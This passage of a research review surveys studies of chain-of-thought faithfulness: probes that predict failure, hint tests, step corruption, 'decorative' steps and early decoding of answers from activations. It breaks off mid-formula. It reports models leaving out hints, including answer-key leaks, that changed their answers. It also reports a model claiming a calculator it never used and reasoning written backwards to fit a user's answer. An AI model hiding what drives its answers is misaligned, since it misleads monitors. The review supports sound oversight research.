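The researchers sampled 144,000 solutions from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mostly to very difficult mathematics problems. They divided the solutions into steps of at least 400 tokens, so each step is a long passage. For every incorrect solution, they ran eight continuations from about every second step, and 16 from some of those steps. Of Qwen3-8B's incorrect solutions, 53% were capability gaps, about 38% had a point of no return and about 9% were near misses.

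These types depend on the limits of the rollouts. The original solutions could be about 16,000 tokens long, but each continuation stopped after 4,096. If the model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, its continuations from the start would all fail, and the problem could be labelled a capability gap. A rollout also counts as a success if its answer is correct, even if the argument behind it is invalid, so rollouts measure the chance of a right answer rather than of sound reasoning.

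### Which failures a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on activations from two layers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. At the end of a solution, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and where the final answer appeared, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance as evidence that the activations contain information beyond the text.

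They counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the incorrect solution at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of solutions with a point of no return, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. The cutoff partly explains these high rates. Only 17% of the model's solutions were incorrect, so a well-calibrated probe will give most solutions a score above 50%, including many that fail. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct solutions.

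The difference between the types is more informative than the overall rate. After the researchers controlled for the solution's length, the position of the answer, the problem's difficulty and the model's best prospects at the start, a point of no return was still more likely to be missed than a near miss, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 4B model. This may be because a model on a wrong track can still write a complete, orderly solution, while near misses may contain more visible doubt. Measuring the text classifier's miss rates by type would help to test this explanation, but the researchers did not do so.

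Whether a probe ranks points of no return as more promising than near misses depends on how researchers train it, so the ranking doesn't establish that the model represents them that way. A second probe read the same activations but used rollout success rates as its training labels for incorrect solutions. For the 8B model, the original probe ranked a random solution with a point of no return above a random near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in which steps they could attend to and how they weighted them, so the labels may not be the only cause.

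Transcoder features modestly improved a classifier on a related task, distinguishing capability gaps from points of no return using one incorrect solution per problem. For the 8B model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.721 with transcoder features and 0.646 with ordinary activations, while the best baseline without activations scored 0.666. But the transcoders supplied 40 times as many input values as the activations, and the researchers did not test a random encoding of the same size. The improvement may have come only from giving the classifier more features to choose from.

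### Locating the point of no return

Points of no return tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through the 4B model's solutions and 75% through the 8B model's. This makes it possible to guess their position from length alone. For a solution with L steps, the researchers' *length rule* predicts

step = round(f × (L − 1))

where they choose the fraction f on other problems. If f is 0.75 and there are 21 steps, the rule picks step 15. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the point of no return.

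The researchers trained a *pointer probe* to choose the step from the activations of a complete 4B solution. On 2,289 solutions to new problems, it was right 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. They trained it ten times, using five random starting points and two versions of the training objective, and it never beat the length rule. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that predicts rollout success rates, and it also did worse than the length rule.

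However, the pointer probe did more than copy the length rule. On about a third of solutions, only one of the two was right, and about half the time it was the probe. When the researchers averaged the five pointer probes from each version of the objective, one of the averages beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). The activations may therefore contain some information about the failing step that the individual probes could not use reliably.

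#### Why the text so far may not be enough

A probe that monitors a solution as the model writes it faces an additional problem, because whether a step is the point of no return can depend on what happens later in the same attempt. Suppose the model has a good chance of success until it makes a mistake in step 4. In 16 of every 100 continuations, it corrects the mistake in step 5, which raises its chance of success to 50%. In the other 84, it never recovers. Its chance after step 4 is therefore 8%, below the cutoff of 10%.

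Of the 100 continuations, 8 end correctly and 92 incorrectly. In 84 of the incorrect ones, step 4 is the point of no return. In the other 8, the model recovers before failing again, so V* at step 4 is at least 0.5 and the point of no return comes later, if at all. All 92 incorrect solutions have the same text up to step 4, so the model's activations up to that point are also the same. No probe that reads only those activations can tell the two groups of incorrect solutions apart. At best, it can estimate the probability that step 4 is the point of no return as 84/92, or about 91%.

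Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version, that a function of the text so far can recover V* exactly only if V* is the same for all incorrect solutions that share that text. They do not measure how much V* varies in practice. It may vary very little, as it would if the model's chance of success stayed the same from the current step until it answered.

This argument can't explain the pointer probe's failure, because that probe reads the whole solution. The researchers think noisy labels are the main reason. If each continuation independently had a 20% chance of success, eight continuations would all fail about 17% of the time, so a recoverable step can look hopeless. They also labelled some of the 4B model's solutions twice, with different numbers of rollouts. Of the 815 solutions that had a point of no return when labelled with fewer rollouts, 84 were labelled as a different type with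 more. In addition, for about half of the solutions, the activation used for the final step came from a position in an earlier step, and the researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

Rollouts can find the point of no return directly. The researchers simulated a search that checks a few points in a solution and then narrows the interval where V* falls to 0.1 or below. The search came within two steps of the labelled point in 80.4% of cases, after checking an average of 6.6 points per solution. The 80.4% is not comparable with the probes' accuracy, because the search used the same rollout results that had determined the labels. With four to eight continuations at each point, examining one solution would take about 26 to 53. The search also needs the correct answer to grade the continuations, so developers could use it to study failures on problems with known answers, but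 not to rescue a solution to a new problem.

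## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A false step in a chain of thought can cause a wrong answer only if the model uses that step. Researchers test this by changing the prompt or the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Some tests check whether something the chain doesn't mention influenced the answer, while others measure how much the answer depends on the chain's content.

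### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the hint test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

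Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. The chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint.

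| What the hint claims | Switches where the chain acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

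These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second classifier, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some switches may not be due to the hint, since any change to a prompt can change an answer. Adding a sentence that favours no option would show how often this happens.

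By keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement. But the models were prompted to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to mention the hint.

A model can also use its chain without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes chains that failed the hint test and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the chain. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted option, and that argument might then determine the answer. The chain would still be unfaithful if a faithful chain must include whatever decided the answer, but someone monitoring the model would be reading text the model had used.

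### Truncated and corrupted chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written steps by cutting them short before asking for an answer, inserting mistakes, or replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after these changes, the model may have settled on it without the written steps.

How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied considerably between tasks and did not correlate strongly with how much the chain improved accuracy. Dependence was greatest on AQuA and LogiQA, which both involve logical reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on the chain there because they had limited ability to do those tasks without it.

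Later studies estimate how much each step contributes. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They first measure how far the correct answer leads:

LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

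Here S is the average spread of the model's logits on unaltered chains. They then corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and compute the *Normalized Logit Difference Decay*:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

In one of the paper's examples, the corruption changes "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "She has 15 × 2 = 32 eggs". Suppose S is 2, and the correct token leads by 8 with the clean chain and by 2 with the corrupted one. LD is then 4 for the clean chain and 1 for the corrupted one, so NLDD is 75%. If the correct token instead trailed by 2 with the corrupted chain, NLDD would be 125%. A negative NLDD means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

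S is the same for both chains, so it cancels out, and the example gives 75% whatever the value of S. Ye and colleagues present S as a way to make different models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the clean lead.

They tested three models on 100 problems from each of three tasks: GSM8K, logical deductions about made-up categories (PrOntoQA), and matching brackets. The table gives the average NLDD, followed by the step with the largest effect, which they call the *reasoning horizon*.

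| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% (step 6 of 8) | 96.1% (step 5 of 8) | 61.5% (step 6 of 8) |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6% (step 16 of 16) | 84.3% (step 16 of 16) | −52.5% (step 11 of 16) |
| Brackets | 3.0% (step 11 of 12) | 9.5% (step 11 of 12) | 12.5% (step 9 of 12) |

The researchers place the horizon 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps have little or negative effect, but their figures range from 63% to 100%. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the effect peaks at the last step, so there are no later steps where it could fade. The researchers acknowledge that a low score late in the chain could mean that the earlier steps were already enough to answer. A high score is also ambiguous, because deleting the later steps may have caused part of the effect. Cutting the chain at the same point without adding an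 error would separate the effect of the deletion from that of the error.

Gemma's negative score is the most striking result, because the model was 99% accurate on PrOntoQA. Ye and colleagues infer that it had already computed its answers and that the chain interfered with them. The wording of the corruptions might also contribute. One changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", which could push a model towards answering "False" on problems where that is correct.

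### "True" and "decorative" steps

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the developers of CRV) argues that corrupting one step at a time can miss steps that matter. Corrupting a step should change the answer if every step is needed, but it may not if either that step or its context (the steps before it) would be enough. Suppose a model solves the pens problem and adds, "Check: 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7." If researchers corrupt only the check, the model can still get 7 from the original working. If they corrupt the original working instead, the check is the only correct working left.

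Zhao and colleagues therefore measure a step's effect with its context intact and again with its context perturbed. They perturb text by adding small random amounts to its numbers. They then append "The final result is" and record the probability P of the answer that the model gives after its full, unaltered chain:

N = P(intact context, intact step) − P(intact context, perturbed step)

U = P(perturbed context, intact step) − P(perturbed context, perturbed step)

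True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |U|) / 2

For the check, suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93 with the working intact, and 0.70 and 0.10 with it perturbed. Then N is 0.02, which alone would make the check look almost useless, but U is 0.60 and the score is 0.31.

The researchers call a step *decorative* if it has minimal influence on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, decorative steps make up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Few steps have a large effect. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues also looked at steps in which a model appears to check its work, and found that about 12% were decorative in the Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model.

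These shares probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score misses any effect that works through later steps. Early in a hard problem, the probability of the final answer may be near zero whether or not the step is intact. This could partly explain why later steps score higher on average.

Pruning is better evidence that many steps are dispensable, because it removes them together. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on pruned chains. Its average chain on MATH shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, although the paper reports a 66% reduction. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

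#### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones. They added this direction to wrong steps the model had ignored, to see whether its correct answer became wrong. They subtracted it from wrong steps that had misled the model, to see whether its answer became correct. The table shows how often each change occurred on MATH at each method's best layer, with results for a random direction of the same size in brackets. The researchers found the direction using problems from a different competition.

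| Model | Correct answer became wrong | Wrong answer became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |

This is good evidence that the direction affects whether Qwen uses a step, but for the other two models, random directions corrected wrong answers almost as often. The test for wrong answers also accepts any wrong answer, not just the one that follows from the altered step, so some changes may come from general damage to the calculation.

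### Why a step without an effect may still be true

When deleting a written step doesn't change the answer, the most common reason may be that other steps contain the same information. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7", deleting the first line still leaves the subtotal, 12, in the second. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that, in the vast majority of cases, intervening on a single step had no meaningful effect because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

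*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates how redundant a chain is by removing steps. Removing a step changed the answer 37% of the time for a MiniMax model and 91% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. The paper infers from these rates that MiniMax has about three redundant routes to the answer and DeepSeek-R1 has about one. However, the rate would also be low if the model were ignoring its chain. Removing several steps that contain the same information would help distinguish these cases. The steps are redundant if removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged but removing all of them changes it.

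A written step can also accurately describe a calculation the model did in its activations, even if the answer doesn't depend on the text. Corruption tests therefore can't establish whether a chain is faithful. To find out, researchers have to compare the text with what the activations encode.

Reading a chain of thought doesn't reliably reveal which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as how much adding it raises the likelihood of the final answer. Models fine-tuned to pick out important steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

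### How difficulty changes the chain's role

A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps needs them less. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model depends more on its written steps as problems get harder. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step in each answer, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

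On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operator. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, their changes included confidently asserting a wrong answer. They sorted the 21,238 continuations into three classes. In a *silent bypass*, the model reaches the correct answer without addressing the error. In a *self-correction*, it points out the error and recovers. In *error propagation*, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

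| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

The datasets differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu also tried both kinds of change on the same tasks. Asserting wrong answers on GSM8K produced only 6.5% error propagation. On BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, changing numbers produced 64.5% and textual changes produced 18.6%, so the kind of change can matter a great deal. Jia and Mu's regression attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty, but it uses groups of tasks as difficulty levels, so other differences between the groups also count as difficulty.

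The cleanest comparison is within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of change stay the same. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Some of this difference could arise because more of the original correct answers on hard subjects were lucky guesses, which any disturbance might overturn. Having the model continue from a harmless paraphrase would measure this effect. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words than silent bypasses did.

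Silent bypasses made up between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations without error propagation, depending on the instructions given to the model that classified them. Two human annotators agreed completely on which continuations showed error propagation, but they found less of it on BBH than the automatic labels showed. In a random sample, they put the rates at 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BBH. Error propagation still increases with difficulty, but the gap between MMLU and BBH is smaller than in the automatic labels.

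Results on other models suggest that training also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had error propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three datasets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, despite being less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu suggest that the DeepSeek model's reasoning training taught it to check its work.

Error propagation also depended on the error's position, falling from 33.5% for changes a quarter of the way through the chain to 22.5% for changes three quarters of the way through. Ye and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found larger effects from late changes, but they made the model answer straight after the altered step, when a late step supplies a nearly finished answer. When a model can continue, an early error has more later steps to affect.

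#### Reading the class from activations

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations before, at and after the altered text. The best probe for silent bypass was 79.4% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 67% accuracy for always predicting the most common class. The best probe for error propagation was 86.2% accurate, and the best one for all three classes was 75.3% accurate. The three-class probe had reached 99.9% with earlier labels based on keywords, largely because those labels reflected the kind of change the researchers had made to the text.

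The difficulty confound could explain much of the remaining success. A probe that detected GSM8K problems and always predicted silent bypass for them would be right 94.5% of the time. On 198 human-labelled continuations, the bypass probe was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.6% for always predicting bypass. It beat that baseline on MMLU, matched it on GSM8K and did worse on BBH.

The probes' directions gave little control over the model. Adding one direction never reliably changed a continuation's class, and the strongest setting, which used eight directions, changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

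### When the test changes the mechanism

These experiments depend on the assumption that a model treats an altered step as it would treat its own. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average.

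Kang and colleagues altered the total just before the model restated it, and the model copied the altered value about half the time. They infer that in the other half it had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought, but it could also have worked out 546 again from "541 + 5", which was still in the chain.

More importantly, when the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the altered step in about two thirds to three quarters of cases, depending on whether another model or the researchers classified them. If a model stops relying on a step when it detects an error there, the test will show no dependence even when the model normally uses that step.

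To test this, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unaltered problems, then forced it to use those patterns while processing an altered step. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns from other altered problems, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the patterns did not by itself cause the increase. Patching activations instead of text also had the most effect in the middle layers. This fits the idea that early layers detect the problem and later ones act too late to use the inserted value.

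This is strong evidence that editing the text of a step can understate how much a model normally depends on that step. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of step in an easy task, and the pattern was weaker for most other steps. Fixing the attention patterns is also an intervention, and it may make the model rely on a step more than it usually would.

#### A better design

One improvement is to use interchange interventions, which give each test a predicted answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had models follow two to six links through a list of made-up facts, stating each result. For each step, they made a second prompt with one fact changed, so that both the step's result and the final answer were different. They copied the activations for the new result into the original run and counted a success only if the model gave the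 predicted answer.

At layer 8 of Qwen3-4B, inserting the activations at the target position worked 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% at a random position. Inserting them after the model had answered never worked, as expected. Replacing the underlying fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time. Editing the written step on the same problems worked 88.2% of the time, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written step.

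Patching at layer 8 may understate how much the answer depends on the written steps, because it leaves the original information from earlier layers available, whereas editing the text changes a step at every layer. Text editing exceeded the 83%, so that figure is not a true ceiling. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may partly reflect the task, because a model that can add three-digit numbers can easily detect a wrong sum.

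In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of patches fell from 68.4% on problems with two links to 29.7% on problems with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the model's written steps become more decorative as problems get harder, the opposite of the trend in Gemma. But the success rate of text edits also fell, by at least 28 percentage points, so the model may often have used the altered step and then failed to complete the remaining links.

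Requiring a predicted answer prevents researchers from counting general damage as dependence, but the model can still compensate for the change. A stronger design would add the Brown researchers' controls. Researchers would patch a step in the same problems under three conditions: with attention free to adjust, with attention fixed to patterns from unaltered runs, and with attention fixed to patterns from altered runs. If the first two conditions gave similar results, a shift in attention probably wasn't hiding the model's normal dependence on the step. Researchers could also check whether later steps use the wrong number when the model makes a mistake on its own. This would require no intervention, but such mistakes are more common on hard problems, so the comparison would have to control for difficulty.

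## Comparing stated reasoning with what activations encode

Researchers check a written chain of reasoning against the activations by choosing a quantity, such as a subtotal or the final answer, and trying to decode it from the activations at each token. They then compare the point where decoding first succeeds with the point where the quantity appears in the text.

Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7". If 12 becomes decodable just before the model writes it, and 7 only during the second step, the order of the calculation matches the text. If 7 is already decodable at the end of the question, the model may have recalled the answer, or it may have already calculated the same two steps that it later wrote out. Timing alone can't show which happened.

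### Explanations of two-hop answers

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, study explanations that a model writes after it has answered. These are not chains of thought, because the answer can't depend on text that comes after it. In their main test, each question needs two steps of recall. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can go from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. Bergman is the *bridge object*, which the question doesn't mention. The method has three steps:

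1. The model answers and explains its answer. A second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the bridge object that the explanation names.
2. The researchers take activations from several layers at the last token of "Persona". They use Patchscopes, a method that has a language model put the content of an activation into words.
3. The explanation scores 1 if any of these descriptions contains the bridge object it named, and 0 otherwise.

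The score measures whether the explanation agrees with the activations, so an explanation that names the wrong director still scores 1 if the activations encode the same wrong director. In the paper's opening example, the answer is correct but the explanation is unfaithful, because it names Morris Halle while the activations encode Noam Chomsky.

The last three columns of the table cover only the questions that each model answered correctly.

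| Model | Correct answers | Explanation names the right bridge object | Activations encode the right bridge object | Explanation agrees with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the right bridge object only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. But Patchscopes may also have missed bridge objects that the models did encode, so a score of 0 is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

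A score of 1 also doesn't show that the model used the bridge object instead of the direct association. Swapping the encoded director for one from another country, as in the Dallas experiment, would test this. *NeuroFaith* does intervene on activations, but for a different task, classifying news articles and legal texts. It removes a concept's direction from the activations and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes.

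Steering the three Gemma models with the difference between the average activations for faithful and unfaithful explanations made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful two-hop explanations faithful. Suppressing a hallucination direction taken from earlier work had almost the same effect (9% to 10%), so the improvement may not be specific to faithfulness. To judge the benefit, one would also need the rate for a random direction and the number of faithful explanations that steering made unfaithful.

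### How early the answer can be decoded

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compare timing in real chains of thought. They call a chain *performative* if the activations already indicate the final answer with high confidence while the text continues as though the question were open. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, and on GPQA-Diamond. Every question has four options. From an unfinished chain, they predicted which option the model would finally choose, using three methods:

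- An *attention probe* reads one layer's activations for all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to give the most weight.
- In *forced answering*, the researchers cut the chain short and make the model choose immediately.
- A *monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the option that the chain has settled on, or says that it can't tell.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. According to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, the best probe averaged 88% accuracy across all positions. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

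The researchers summarise this as a *performativity rate*, the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise along the chain. For example, the rate is high if the probe's accuracy starts at 90% and rises little while the monitor's climbs from 20%. The table gives the rates, with forced-answering rates in brackets.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 (0.505) | 0.012 (0.010) |
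| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 (0.334) | 0.227 (0.185) |

The difference between easy and hard questions is much larger for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also compares how quickly the probe's and monitor's results change, not how high they are, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a rate of zero.

On the same MMLU questions, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought. This suggests that how early a probe can decode the answer depends on how hard the question is for that model, as well as on the kind of question.

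#### Whether the remaining text is idle

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. One of these chains was for a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

But the rest of a chain can still be useful after the probe reaches high confidence. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. No such change happened in the 215 chains, but this is known only once a chain is complete, and their later steps could still have been checking the answer.

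Stopping the model early gives a better idea of how much the text contributes. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Goodfire reports using 33% fewer tokens on GPQA with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU, most of the text after the stopping point was therefore unnecessary for choosing an option, although it may still have justified the choice soundly.

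The researchers also counted the steps where a chain backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 high-confidence chains and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect genuine uncertainty. Difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write "wait" more often. If individual steps reflected changes in the model's preferred answer, they should occur close to shifts in the probe's confidence. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the two, and the results varied with the model, the dataset and how many steps apart still counted as close.

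### Arithmetic worked out while writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Their problems are short lists of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". Three worked examples show the model how to write out the solution, one substitution at a time.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems. They tested the probes on 2,000 problems that shared no arithmetic expressions with the training set. The table shows the best probe accuracy before and during the chain of thought for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems.

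| Variable | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Eight other models showed a similar pattern on problems that needed two operations. The probes typically succeeded a few tokens before the number appeared in the text.

One variant of the task includes a variable that isn't needed for the answer. The probes recovered its value with at most 44% accuracy, even though calculating it took only one addition. A probe that did the arithmetic itself should have recovered this value too, so the high scores for the other variables more likely reflect results that the model had calculated.

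Kudo and colleagues also patched activations after the model had written its chain. Changing activations from the chain could change the final answer, but changing activations from the original problem could not. Together with the probes, this is good evidence that the model got its answer from the chain, but not of how it performs each addition. A model may write "2 + 3 = 5" at the moment it calculates 5 and still give a wrong account of its method when asked, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59.

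### Does task type explain the difference?

Task type probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Boppana and colleagues used the same models and probes on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA, which requires more steps, and found that answers could be decoded early mainly on MMLU. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, a value could be decoded before the chain of thought about half the time if it needed one operation, and hardly ever if it needed three. Both results would follow if models encode early whatever they can recall or calculate in a single pass, and need the written steps for the rest.

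The results could also depend on the type of probe. Goodfire reports that linear probes reading one token's activation were at most 32% accurate on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. If the researchers had used only those probes, they might have concluded that the activations did not encode the answer until late in the chain of thought.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a small project from a mentorship programme, trained single-token linear probes to predict the correct option on 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For Gemma-3-27B, probe accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260 tokens. This could mean that the model settled on an answer late, or that the probes could not detect the answer earlier.

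Kudo and colleagues' probes also read single tokens. Their problems all have the same layout, so the relevant tokens always appear in the same places, but the probes could still have missed information spread over several tokens. A direct test would apply attention probes and forced answering to the same arithmetic problems, and increase the number of operations while keeping the format the same.

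### Where a written number comes from

A number can appear in both the text and the activations at the same time without coming from the calculation the text describes. Lindsey and colleagues showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with attribution graphs for three similar prompts.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64 that led to the written value 0.8, so the model had done the calculation. In another, the prompt used the cosine of 23423 instead of the square root, which the model can't easily work out. The model wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a value, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

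In the third prompt, the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the hint, getting 0.8 from the user's 4 and the 5 it was about to multiply by. The cosine is about 0.76 if 23423 is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

A method that only checks whether the activations encode the written number could pass both the first and third chains, since both contain 0.8. The graph distinguishes them by tracing where the number came from. The evidence for invention in the second chain is weaker because it relies on the graph showing no calculation, and these graphs omit whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

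### Intermediate steps that stay unwritten

A model can also calculate something that never appears in its text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for such steps in Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation at one token t would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

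J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

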